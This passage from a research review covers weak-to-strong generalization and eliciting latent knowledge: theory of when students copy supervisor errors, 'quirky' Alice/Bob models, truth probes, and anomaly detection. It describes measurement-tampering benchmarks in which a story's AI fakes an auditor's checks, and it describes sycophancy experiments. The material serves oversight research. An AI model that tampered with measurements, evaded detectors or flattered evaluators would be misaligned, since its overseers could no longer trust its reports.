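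The argument holds only if the student can express the truth and any weighted average of two functions it can express. The second condition means that the student's set of functions is convex, as it is when developers freeze a network and train only a linear final layer. The student must also find the function closest to the supervisor across all questions, not just on a sample.

Suppose there are only two questions, so each function is a point in the plane with its two answers as coordinates. The truth is (0, 0), the supervisor is at (0.3, 0.4), and the student can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The student ends up at the closest such point to the supervisor, which is (0.3, 0). It copies the horizontal part of the supervisor's error, which it can express, and drops the vertical part. The first row of the table below shows this case, and the other rows have the supervisor or the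 truth in a different position. Errors in the table are sums of squares over the two questions.

| Truth | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

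The supervisor is equally inaccurate in the first three rows, but the student copies some, all or none of its error. A student that could reach every point in the plane would match the supervisor exactly each time and be no more accurate.

The last row breaks one of the assumptions, because the truth is no longer on the student's axis. The supervisor, the student and their disagreement are the same as in the first row, but now the disagreement makes the student worse. Developers can measure misfit without correct labels, but they can't tell from the misfit whether the student is able to express the truth, and they would need to know that before treating a large misfit as a sign of success.

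Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version for a student that can come close to the truth but not match it. This version adds three error terms, one that grows with the square root of the remaining gap and two that shrink as the student is trained on more labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later relaxed the other conditions in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They extended the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They also analysed mixtures of k strong models, because classifiers don't usually form a convex set. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

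*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for convexity and for a student that can express the truth. Its inequality averages over the randomness in training both models and has a leftover term that can cancel the student's gain. The term disappears when the student's answers match the average answers of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. Such a student averages out chance differences between supervisors but would keep any error they all share. The analysis also suggests that more confident students gain more, which fits the success of the confidence loss on language tasks.

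### Errors the student can't fit

In the misfit argument, the student doesn't copy an error because no function it can learn reproduces that error. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a related explanation for classification, in which copying one error would force the student to make others. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels nine paraphrases of it. A student that treats paraphrases alike can match the wrong label only by getting the other nine wrong. It fits the supervisor's labels better by matching the nine, so it labels all ten reviews correctly.

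Their theorem assumes that the supervisor is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class, that the mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A supervisor that misread sarcasm might mislabel all ten paraphrases of a sarcastic review, so none of them would have a correctly labelled neighbour.

Which examples count as neighbours depends on the student's features. In one example from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor is a pair of crude rules that label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and copy the rules exactly, including their mistakes. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning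 of whole sentences. This student was more accurate than the rules on the reviews they covered, and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word.

Several analyses find that the errors a student copies depend on its features. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a supervisor's mistake affects the student's answers to new questions only if the student can express it through the main directions of variation in its features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of two models that identify the make of a car, one from the body's design and the other from the logo. If the supervisor uses the design, its errors from noisy training data depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo. For a student that uses the logo, these errors act like random noise, and their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of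 labels. This may partly explain why students gain less from supervisors that resemble them.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, the student copies the supervisor's errors on concepts it has learned but filters out noise in the weaker directions of its features. If the supervisor lacks part of the true answer altogether, this limits how well the student can do, and the student discards information it could have used so that it can match the labels.

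Unbalanced training data is a common source of systematic errors. If nearly all the cows in a supervisor's training photos stand on grass, it may learn to identify cows by the grass. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that saw too few examples of a minority group, such as cows on beaches, and students whose own unlabelled data has a similar imbalance. When ordinary finetuning failed, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident. This consistently and substantially improved results on several benchmarks, and it didn't require labels showing which examples belonged to the minority group.

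However, a student can beat its supervisor even when it is able to copy every error. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses a student that can represent its supervisor exactly and that trains until it fits every label. The student does no better than guessing when it has too few labels, but its accuracy approaches 100% with enough of them, even though the supervisor's accuracy is close to chance. The student has many more features than examples, and the truth stands out more clearly in its features than in the supervisor's. It can therefore fit the wrong labels through tiny adjustments to many features, which do little harm to its accuracy on new questions. Whether a student copies errors thus depends on which function training finds, as well as which functions the student can express.

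### Errors the student hasn't learned yet

A student that could copy its supervisor's error may still avoid it because training ends before the student learns it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for a small image classifier. The images contain easy signals, hard signals or both. In a photo of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can use the easy signals but has to guess when an image contains only hard ones. When an image contains both, the supervisor usually labels it correctly from the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from the same image. The student can then recognise images on which its supervisor could only guess.

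With plenty of labels, the student reached almost perfect accuracy on new images early in training, while it still disagreed with many of its supervisor's labels. But when Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rate rose to about the supervisor's. In the GPT-4 experiments, too, accuracy often peaked and then fell.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that early stopping can have this effect in even simpler networks, which keep a layer of random features fixed and train only the layer above it. They also prove that, in a broad class of such models, the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, so a strong student can't become accurate by learning from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. This seems to conflict with Wu and Sahai's result, perhaps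 because the two papers measure error differently. Wu and Sahai count only whether the student's score has the right sign, so a score of +0.01 is correct when the truth is +1. Under the squared error that Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues use, the same score would be almost as bad as zero.

Regularisation can have much the same effect as early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits the noise in its training data, and a student with a further penalty can remove some of that noise. The student needs no special knowledge to do this, because the further penalty corrects a flaw in how the supervisor was trained. If the supervisor's penalty was already too large, the student can never do better, because a further penalty shrinks coefficients that are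 already too small.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the benefit can be large. In some cases the student's error falls with more data at the best possible rate, even though the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. The limit Medvedev and colleagues proved evidently depends on assumptions that don't hold here.

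In most of these accounts the student has some advantage, such as better features, a stronger penalty or earlier stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its supervisor without one. Their supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, with the same features and training rule, and both train to completion without a penalty. The student can do better because it sees a limited number of labels.

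Suppose the model has 1,000 coefficients. A student that sees the supervisor's answers to 1,000 independent inputs can solve for every coefficient and becomes an exact copy. With 300 inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the answers equally well, and training picks the smallest. That set can capture only the part of the supervisor that lies in those 300 directions. If this part holds more of the supervisor's signal and less of its noise, the student does better than the supervisor. The student misses too much of the signal when it has too few labels and copies too much of the noise when it has too many. It may beat the supervisor over one range of label counts, over two separate ranges, or at every count below 1,000, depending on how noisy the supervisor's training data was and how unevenly the inputs vary.

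Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more features than the supervisor. In some conditions, the student still beat the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. In others, it beat the supervisor once it had enough features, and more labels then helped. They conclude that the scarcer of labels and features determines how much of the supervisor's error the student copies.

Language models show a similar pattern. In the experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), models of various sizes learned to predict text from another model's output probabilities. Students larger than their supervisors could beat them, but only with limited data. As the training data grew from 8 billion towards 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the student's loss fell below the supervisor's, then rose until the two matched. According to the paper, this happens because a larger student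 can represent the supervisor's behaviour, and will reproduce it everywhere after seeing enough of it. But these students learned language from the supervisor's outputs, whereas a student in the ELK setting starts with its own knowledge, which might delay the return to copying.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If students filter out some errors and copy others, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai, examines how to choose between several supervisors or combine their labels. In its example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can express.

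A more accurate supervisor can produce a less accurate student, as the student on the horizontal axis shows. With the truth at (0, 0), a supervisor at (0.1, 2) has a squared error of 4.01, and one at (0.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.25. The first supervisor's student lands on (0.1, 0), with a squared error of 0.01, while the second's lands on (0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by how far the student's error exceeds what it would be with correct labels.

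Comparing the supervisors with one another shows how their errors differ, but it doesn't reveal an error they all share. This is a serious gap if the supervisors are people with the same misconception. Filling it takes some correct labels, though perhaps not many. The number depends on how many supervisors are compared and how close the choice between them is, not on how many features the student has. These results hold for students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear classifier on frozen features, so they don't directly cover finetuning a whole network.

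### Why a strong enough student may learn the errors anyway

Most of these explanations assume a limit on what the student can express, how long it trains or how many labels it sees. Without those limits, the Bayesian calculation favours copying. If the student's hypotheses include an exact copy of the supervisor with a nonzero prior probability, enough labels will make that copy the most probable hypothesis.

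This doesn't follow merely from the student being more capable. A chess master doesn't necessarily know which blunders a particular beginner will make, and a model may need far more capacity to reproduce another model's mistakes than to do the task well. In the earlier calculation, if predicting a supervisor's errors required specifying all of its 100 million parameters, at one nat each, copying the errors would save more nats than it used only after about 160 million examples with 30% wrong labels. The students in the GPT-4 chess experiments trained on 50,000 examples.

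A student rarely needs to copy its supervisor perfectly, because a short rule such as "wrong on long prompts" may predict many of the supervisor's errors and is far simpler than a full copy. Developers could weaken the evidence about these errors by using fewer labels or giving each one less weight, but this would also weaken the evidence about the task.

How hard an error is to copy also depends on what the student learned in pretraining. The GPT-4 models had not trained to predict the outputs of smaller models, which may be why the smaller models' errors were hard to copy. They had trained on a lot of human writing, though, so a model that learns from a person's labels may already have learned much of what it needs to copy that person's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the GPT-4 experiments, but that trend could reverse when the supervisor is a person.

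## Testbeds whose labellers err on purpose

When a small model supervises a large one, researchers don't choose the small model's mistakes and often can't tell what rule they follow. Some researchers have instead written the rule that produces the errors, as Burns and colleagues did on a small scale by flipping labels. They can then see whether a model or probe follows the rule or the truth on questions where the two disagree.

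### Alice answers correctly and Bob doesn't

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned language models to answer the same questions in two ways. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a fixed but faulty rule when it contains "Bob". The questions come from 12 datasets, five of them on arithmetic, and all have two possible answers.

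| Question | What Bob goes by |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
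| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a negation |
| Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |
| Is this sum, difference, product, square or modular sum correct? | Whether it matches the true result with the first digit raised by one |

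For example, Alice accepts 727 as the answer to 312 + 415, while Bob accepts 827. Most of Bob's other rules are shortcuts a careless person might take.

Mallen and colleagues took eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and finetuned each one separately on each dataset, which gave them 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, a finetuning method that makes only a limited change to a model's weights, to disturb the models as little as possible.

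They also ranked the questions by difficulty. Questions about small cities and little-read books ranked as harder, as did arithmetic with large numbers. For the three datasets built on text passages, they measured difficulty by the average error of models from the Pythia family, which also included six of the eight models they finetuned. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

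### Reading the truth while the model answers as Bob

The main test trains a probe only on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. Alice's easy questions stand for cases that people can check and the model answers truthfully, and Bob's hard questions stand for cases that people can't check and the model answers unreliably.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) has a slightly different meaning here, because there is no separate supervisor. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method used logistic regression to fit a linear classifier to activations recorded after appending each of the two possible answers to the question. Its AUROC on Bob's hard questions was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. When Mallen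 and colleagues fitted and tested probes on questions of all difficulties, the same method recovered 89% of the gap.

The results behind these averages varied widely by dataset. When transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on reviews and hemispheres, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that PGR means little. Mallen and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to the models' difficulty in learning Bob's errors on those datasets.

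As in Jayabahu's experiment, a probe fitted only to truthful prompts could detect either the truth or the model's answer. If the probe is tested on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC near 1 means it follows the truth, and one near 0 means it follows Bob's answers.

Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Early layers carried little information about either. The last layer still encoded the truth, since a probe fitted there with correct labels in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86 on hard questions, almost as high as in Alice's prompts. The late probes failed because their training data did not rule out the wrong direction.

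A developer who can't check the hard answers has to choose the layer without them. Mallen and colleagues measured each layer's AUROC on new questions of the kind used to fit the probe, then took the earliest layer that got at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's score. If the best layer scored 0.90, this rule would pick the first layer to reach 0.88. The 75% and 89% results use this rule, so they don't depend on picking the layer that did best on Bob's questions.

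Mallen and colleagues also fitted probes to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's. These probes didn't switch to predicting the model's output either, which suggests that the model represents Bob's answer even when it is answering as Alice. ELK benefits from the truth remaining readable while the model gives a false answer. But because the mistaken labeller's view also remains readable when the model answers correctly, a probe fitted to flawed labels could learn that view and keep predicting it.

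PGR also depends on how the developers train the model. Finetuning all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered the best method's PGR from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model, which was too expensive to retrain). PGR rose with the capability of the original model. For Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the best method's PGR only from 87% to 83%, but it made probes fitted without labels fail almost completely.

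A probe can also find information that a model holds but doesn't use. To test for this, Mallen and colleagues reflected a model's activations across the plane that a probe uses to separate "true" from "false", and checked whether the model's answer changed. The simplest kind of probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Reflection with this probe affected the answers much more than reflection with logistic regression. The probe also generalised better from easy to hard questions, perhaps because it found a direction that the model uses.

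### Recurrent models and more names

The models in these experiments were all transformers, which can look back at every earlier word in a text. Recurrent models instead compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on 11 of the datasets with a recurrent model, Mamba 2.8B, and a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. When probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best probe on the recurrent model had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.75 for the same kind of probe on the transformer. The result evidently doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

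Probe performance depends on the task. On reviews, most probes on the recurrent model scored about 0.98, but on squaring they all scored about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The model's own answers to Alice's hard squaring questions had an AUROC of 0.77. The transformer showed the same pattern. Both models could give fairly good squaring answers as Alice, but none of the probes recovered those answers from Bob's prompts.

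Mallen and colleagues also used activations for a less ambitious task, anomaly detection. An anomaly detector flags cases in which the model seems to be working in an unusual way, so that people know not to trust it, but doesn't supply the right answer. Theirs learned the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from it. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95.

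But every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by checking whether the name was missing. A truth probe can't use this shortcut, because Alice's prompts include both true and false statements. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 32, half of which called for correct answers and half for Bob's errors. They fitted the detectors on four of the truthful names and tested them on 24 names not used in fitting.

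With Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection on modular addition but worsened it or made no difference on every other dataset. On arithmetic the best detectors still scored close to 1, but with Llama 3.1 8B the best detector on each of the other subjects reached only 0.56 to 0.74. This is partly because Llama never properly learned Bob's errors on some datasets, which left little to detect. But it did learn them for reviews and city populations, and detection was poor there too. A probe fitted to tell common misconceptions from correct statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

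During training, their models often learned to answer correctly first, and only later to answer differently for Bob. On a few datasets they started to overfit before they had learned Bob's errors at all. This fits the earlier results in which students avoided their supervisor's mistakes if training stopped early enough. However, these models were also trained on correct answers under the truthful names, which pushed them towards the truth.

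### Truth taught alongside the errors

Those correct answers are the main reason for caution about quirky models. Finetuning taught the models the right answers to Alice's questions, including the hard ones, so it strongly rewarded representing the truth clearly. In the ELK problem, nobody can supply those answers. Mallen and colleagues see training on them as an advantage because it makes the model a better stand-in for a system with more knowledge than its overseers. That is reasonable if such a system would represent the truth as clearly as a quirky model does, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

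The name in the prompt also signals when to follow the truth and when to follow the faulty rule, so the model doesn't have to learn a single rule that fits all the labels. Burns and colleagues' students did have to, because all their labels came from one supervisor and nothing marked the wrong ones. Quirky models therefore give little evidence about which rule a model learns from flawed labels. They test whether someone can recover the truth from a model that has learned both rules but is using the faulty one.

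Mallen and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a model always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives right answers wherever people can check. There would then be no equivalent of Alice's prompts, and a probe fitted to the model's checkable answers might learn this mechanism instead of the truth.

They also doubt that the finding extends to every character a model can imitate. A quirky model needs to represent only two characters on one narrow task, but an ordinary language model can imitate thousands and is unlikely to represent what each would say about every question it reads. They propose testing models that learned from people's preferences, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are reliable. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) moves towards more natural cases by fitting truthfulness probes to Chinese models whose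 censorship was not added for the experiment.

### Sensors that report a good outcome

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses neither the keyword nor the correct answers to hard questions. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. Sometimes all the measurements are positive even though it didn't happen.

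| Task | Measurements | How they can all be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamond still in the vault after a short Python program has run? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The program adds a decoy or rewrites the functions that report on the vault |
| Will an AI in a story meet its profit target? | An auditor's check of the bank's website, a call to the bank and a review of transactions | The AI plans to fake the website, the call and the records |
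| Does a text meet the last condition in a list? | Three features that an editor adds if the condition holds | Other conditions lead the editor to add similar features |
| Is a computer program correct? | Its results on 5 to 10 tests | A faulty program passes all of them |

The first task recreates the SmartVault in code. For the stories and the edited texts, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers, so the ground truth there is only as accurate as GPT-4's judgement.

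Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The developer sees the measurements in both parts but has no correct answers for the untrusted part. The developer first trains a language model to predict the measurements, then tries to turn it into a classifier that scores real successes higher than fake ones, even though all the measurements are positive in both. A classifier that only predicted the measurements would not separate the two, so its AUROC should be about 0.5.

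The simplest baseline finetunes a model on the trusted part alone and hopes that it generalises to the truth. Roger and colleagues compared this with several methods that also use the untrusted part:

- *Evidence of tampering.* If a program fakes the vault's shine but forgets its hardness, the measurements contradict each other. A probe learns to separate such cases from trusted ones, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar to botched tampering inside the model.
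- *Dirtiness.* A probe learns to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted part. The hope is that fake successes look stranger to the model than real ones.
- *Concept erasure.* On the untrusted examples, the method compares the average activations when all the measurements are positive with the average when they aren't, and removes the direction in which the two averages differ. It then fits a probe to the trusted part, which has to rely on whatever information remains.
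- *Exclusion finetuning.* The model practises predicting whether all the measurements are positive, but skips the untrusted examples where they are. It therefore gets no direct practice at calling a fake success a success.

Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond task, including the evidence probe (AUROC 0.93), the dirtiness probe (0.91) and exclusion finetuning (0.89). Roger and colleagues say in one place that these results are close to those of a probe fitted with correct answers, and in another that they fall well short. When the cut-off was chosen without using correct answers, the evidence and dirtiness probes let through fewer than 4% of the fake successes.

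However, this may have little to do with what the model knew beforehand. Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords, symbols and other common words with random letters, which should make knowledge of the language much less useful. The model still predicted the measurements almost as well (an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.96 for all of them together), and the detection methods did about as well as before. The researchers infer that the models mostly pick up patterns in the dataset rather than use their knowledge of code.

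On the stories, the evidence probe again did best, but it scored far below the ceiling, which was almost perfect. Some probes fitted only to the trusted stories, whose labels were all correct, scored well below 0.5 on the harder stories, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The trusted stories all used very simple language, so the harder stories were a large jump. On the edited texts, the evidence probe beat the baselines by less, and on program correctness no new method beat them. Those two datasets contain no cases in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, although the measurements in both were also hard for the models to predict.

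One variation on the stories comes especially close to the ELK problem. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story that stated whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe failed on this variation because it could fit its training examples by learning whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether there was any, which makes it a new kind of human simulator. It had apparently done well on the original stories because what the auditor would find was harder for it to pick up. Finetuning a whole model to predict the evidence worked much better than a probe in this variation, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95. Burns and colleagues saw a failure similar to the probe's when they put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt.

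In all four tasks, the tampering was fixed in advance, so no system was learning to avoid the detector. A system under pressure to avoid it might stop producing the failed tampering attempts that the best method depends on. Roger and colleagues suggest training a model that gains from tampering and testing the detectors against it.

### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

The quirky models learned to make errors when the prompt named "Bob" and to answer correctly when it named "Alice". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use the same effect to limit the harm from flawed feedback. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator in the prompt. The hope is that the model learns to fit its behaviour to the description instead of making the errors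 everywhere.

Harris and colleagues first tried this with political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6,300 prompts, each from one of four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate the responses. With the new method, each training prompt stated the viewpoint behind the response. At test time, the prompt instead described an unbiased evaluator, a description the model had not seen in training. The model then answered pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, and another Claude model judged whether it had treated them even-handedly.

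| Training | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Biased responses, no description | 49.8% |
| Biased responses, shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Biased responses, correct descriptions | 64.8% |

The model learned the bias, since ordinary training on the responses lowered its score by 32 percentage points. With correct descriptions, the drop was 15 points smaller. Shuffled descriptions had no such effect, so the benefit came from matching each description to the right response and not just from the extra text. Still, a developer who had only this biased data would have got more even-handed responses by not training on it, although the original model refused more requests. The judge and the model that wrote the training responses came from the same family, and Harris and colleagues caution that the judge may have favoured familiar patterns.

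Their other experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether the proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and about half the proposed answers were wrong. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each response. When the proposed answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* measured how suggestible the evaluator was and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The new method put this suggestibility in the prompt as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was set to 0% at test time.

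False agreement averaged 47.9% after ordinary training and 21.6% with the new method, while accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to use the stated suggestibility, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 47%, the six successful runs must have averaged about 9%.

The experiment doesn't show a model absorbing its evaluator's errors, though, because the model was just as sycophantic before training, with a false-agreement rate of 47.4%. This rate appears to be a share of all the problems, since it and the 52.6% accuracy add up to 100%. Half the proposed answers were wrong, so the model must have agreed with about 95% of the wrong ones before training.

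The reward also did little to change this in ordinary training, because *s* averaged 1, so agreeing with a wrong answer earned as much on average as rejecting it. When the prompt stated the suggestibility, the model could identify the cases where *s* was below 1, about half of them, in which the truthful answer earned more. The test at 0% extended that pattern. Learning to be honest this way is easier than learning it from an evaluator who always rewards the same mistake.

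The method requires developers to describe how their feedback goes wrong. Harris and colleagues argue that this is easier than giving error-free feedback, which seems right for known faults such as political bias or a weakness for flattery. They acknowledge that the descriptions may contain errors, and that a model might not take an evaluator seriously if the evaluator is unlike any it has encountered. ELK adds that people don't know which of their judgements are mistaken. A model told to expect an evaluator who can't be fooled might report what it knows, or it might imitate the most careful human it can.

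## Whether truth probes read truth, common belief or the expected answer

Fitting a truth probe doesn't change the model, so flawed labels can't add errors to the model, but they can make the probe track something other than truth. Even perfect labels can do this, because the true statements in a dataset usually differ from the false ones in other ways, and a probe that detects one of those differences may still pass the usual tests.

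### From labelled statements to a direction

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred statements such as "Spiders are insects", each labeled true or false. The researcher records one layer's activations at the end of each statement, because a typical language model hasn't processed the whole statement before then. Each statement now has a label and a vector x, a list of several thousand numbers.

The simplest probe subtracts one average from another:

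θ = mean(x for true statements) − mean(x for false statements)

Researchers call θ, the vector of the probe's weights, a truth direction. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the labels.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe can find such a direction in an untrained model. On statements about animals, their probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 when they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. The separation therefore comes from pretraining. But pretraining also teaches a model what people commonly say, so this control doesn't show what the direction measures.

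A probe can be useful whatever it measures. Bao and colleagues used one to filter Llama's answers to trivia questions. Keeping only the answers that the probe rated as probably true raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

### Properties that coincide with truth

In a typical set of simple factual statements, people believe the true ones and reject the false ones. The true statements are also more likely to appear in text, because people mostly write what they believe. When the statements answer questions, the true ones are usually also the expected answers.

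A small calculation shows how common belief can get into a probe. Suppose a model represents truth and popular acceptance along two perpendicular directions, t and c, so that a statement's representation is x = T·t + C·c. T is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and C is 1 for a statement that most people accept and −1 for one they reject. If half the statements are true, and acceptance matches truth for 95% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones, the difference of means between true and false statements is proportional to t + 0.9c. The table gives the scores when the two directions are equally long, and when c is twice as long because acceptance is more salient.

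| Statement | Equal lengths | Acceptance twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted truth | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Rejected truth | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Popular misconception | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| Rejected falsehood | −1.9 | −4.6 |

In the second case the probe gets all the misconceptions wrong, even though every label was correct and the model represents the truth. Logistic regression could use the 5% of statements where acceptance conflicts with truth to learn to ignore acceptance. If the researcher's collection has no such statements, no method can separate truth from acceptance using the labels.

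Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that it is hard to isolate truth from everything that correlates with it, such as how commonly people hold a belief. Their probes did badly on negated statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that the probes failed on negations even when the fitting data included some.

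Bao and colleagues attribute that failure to the models rather than the probes. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. More capable models evidently represent a claim and its negation more consistently. However, the study set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

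Passing the negation test also doesn't show that a probe reads truth rather than accepted belief. The test rules out a probe that responds to a particular word or sentence pattern, but people who accept a claim normally reject its negation, so a probe for accepted belief would pass too. In their discussion of limitations, Bao and colleagues say that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because language models learn largely by imitating human text. They say this raises questions about using such probes on an AI system more intelligent than people.

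### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions are an obvious place to test whether probes read truth or common belief. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, with correct and incorrect answers to each. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to it in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On held-out questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B.

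The probes did much better than the models' own verdicts. In the four models Cho and colleagues compared, the probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.94, while the probability the model gave to an answer being true had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64. The activations therefore distinguish correct answers from misconceptions where the model's stated judgement doesn't. The probes' advantage disappeared on ordinary science and common-sense questions.

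But these probes learned from labels that marked the misconceptions as false, and the ELK problem assumes such labels are unavailable. The popular answer to a TruthfulQA question is often wrong, so a probe might do well by scoring popular claims low. Such a probe would fail on ordinary questions, where the popular answer is usually right.

Probes fitted only to TruthfulQA transferred badly. Across eight models, their average AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, a set of accurate and made-up answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, even though a probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions of the TruthfulQA and HaluEval probes were almost perpendicular.

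Transfer improved when Cho and colleagues fitted each probe to several datasets and tested it on another. The average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, all with at least a billion parameters. It stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for the three GPT-2 models, which were smaller and had no instruction tuning, so either size or tuning could explain the difference. Mixing datasets plausibly helps because a rule such as "popular claims are false" can't fit both misconceptions and ordinary facts.

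These averages measure transfer to ordinary questions. For ELK, the more important test is transfer in the opposite direction, from facts that everyone agrees on to misconceptions that nobody has labelled. High scores on TruthfulQA after fitting to TruthfulQA don't measure that.

### Cues in the wording

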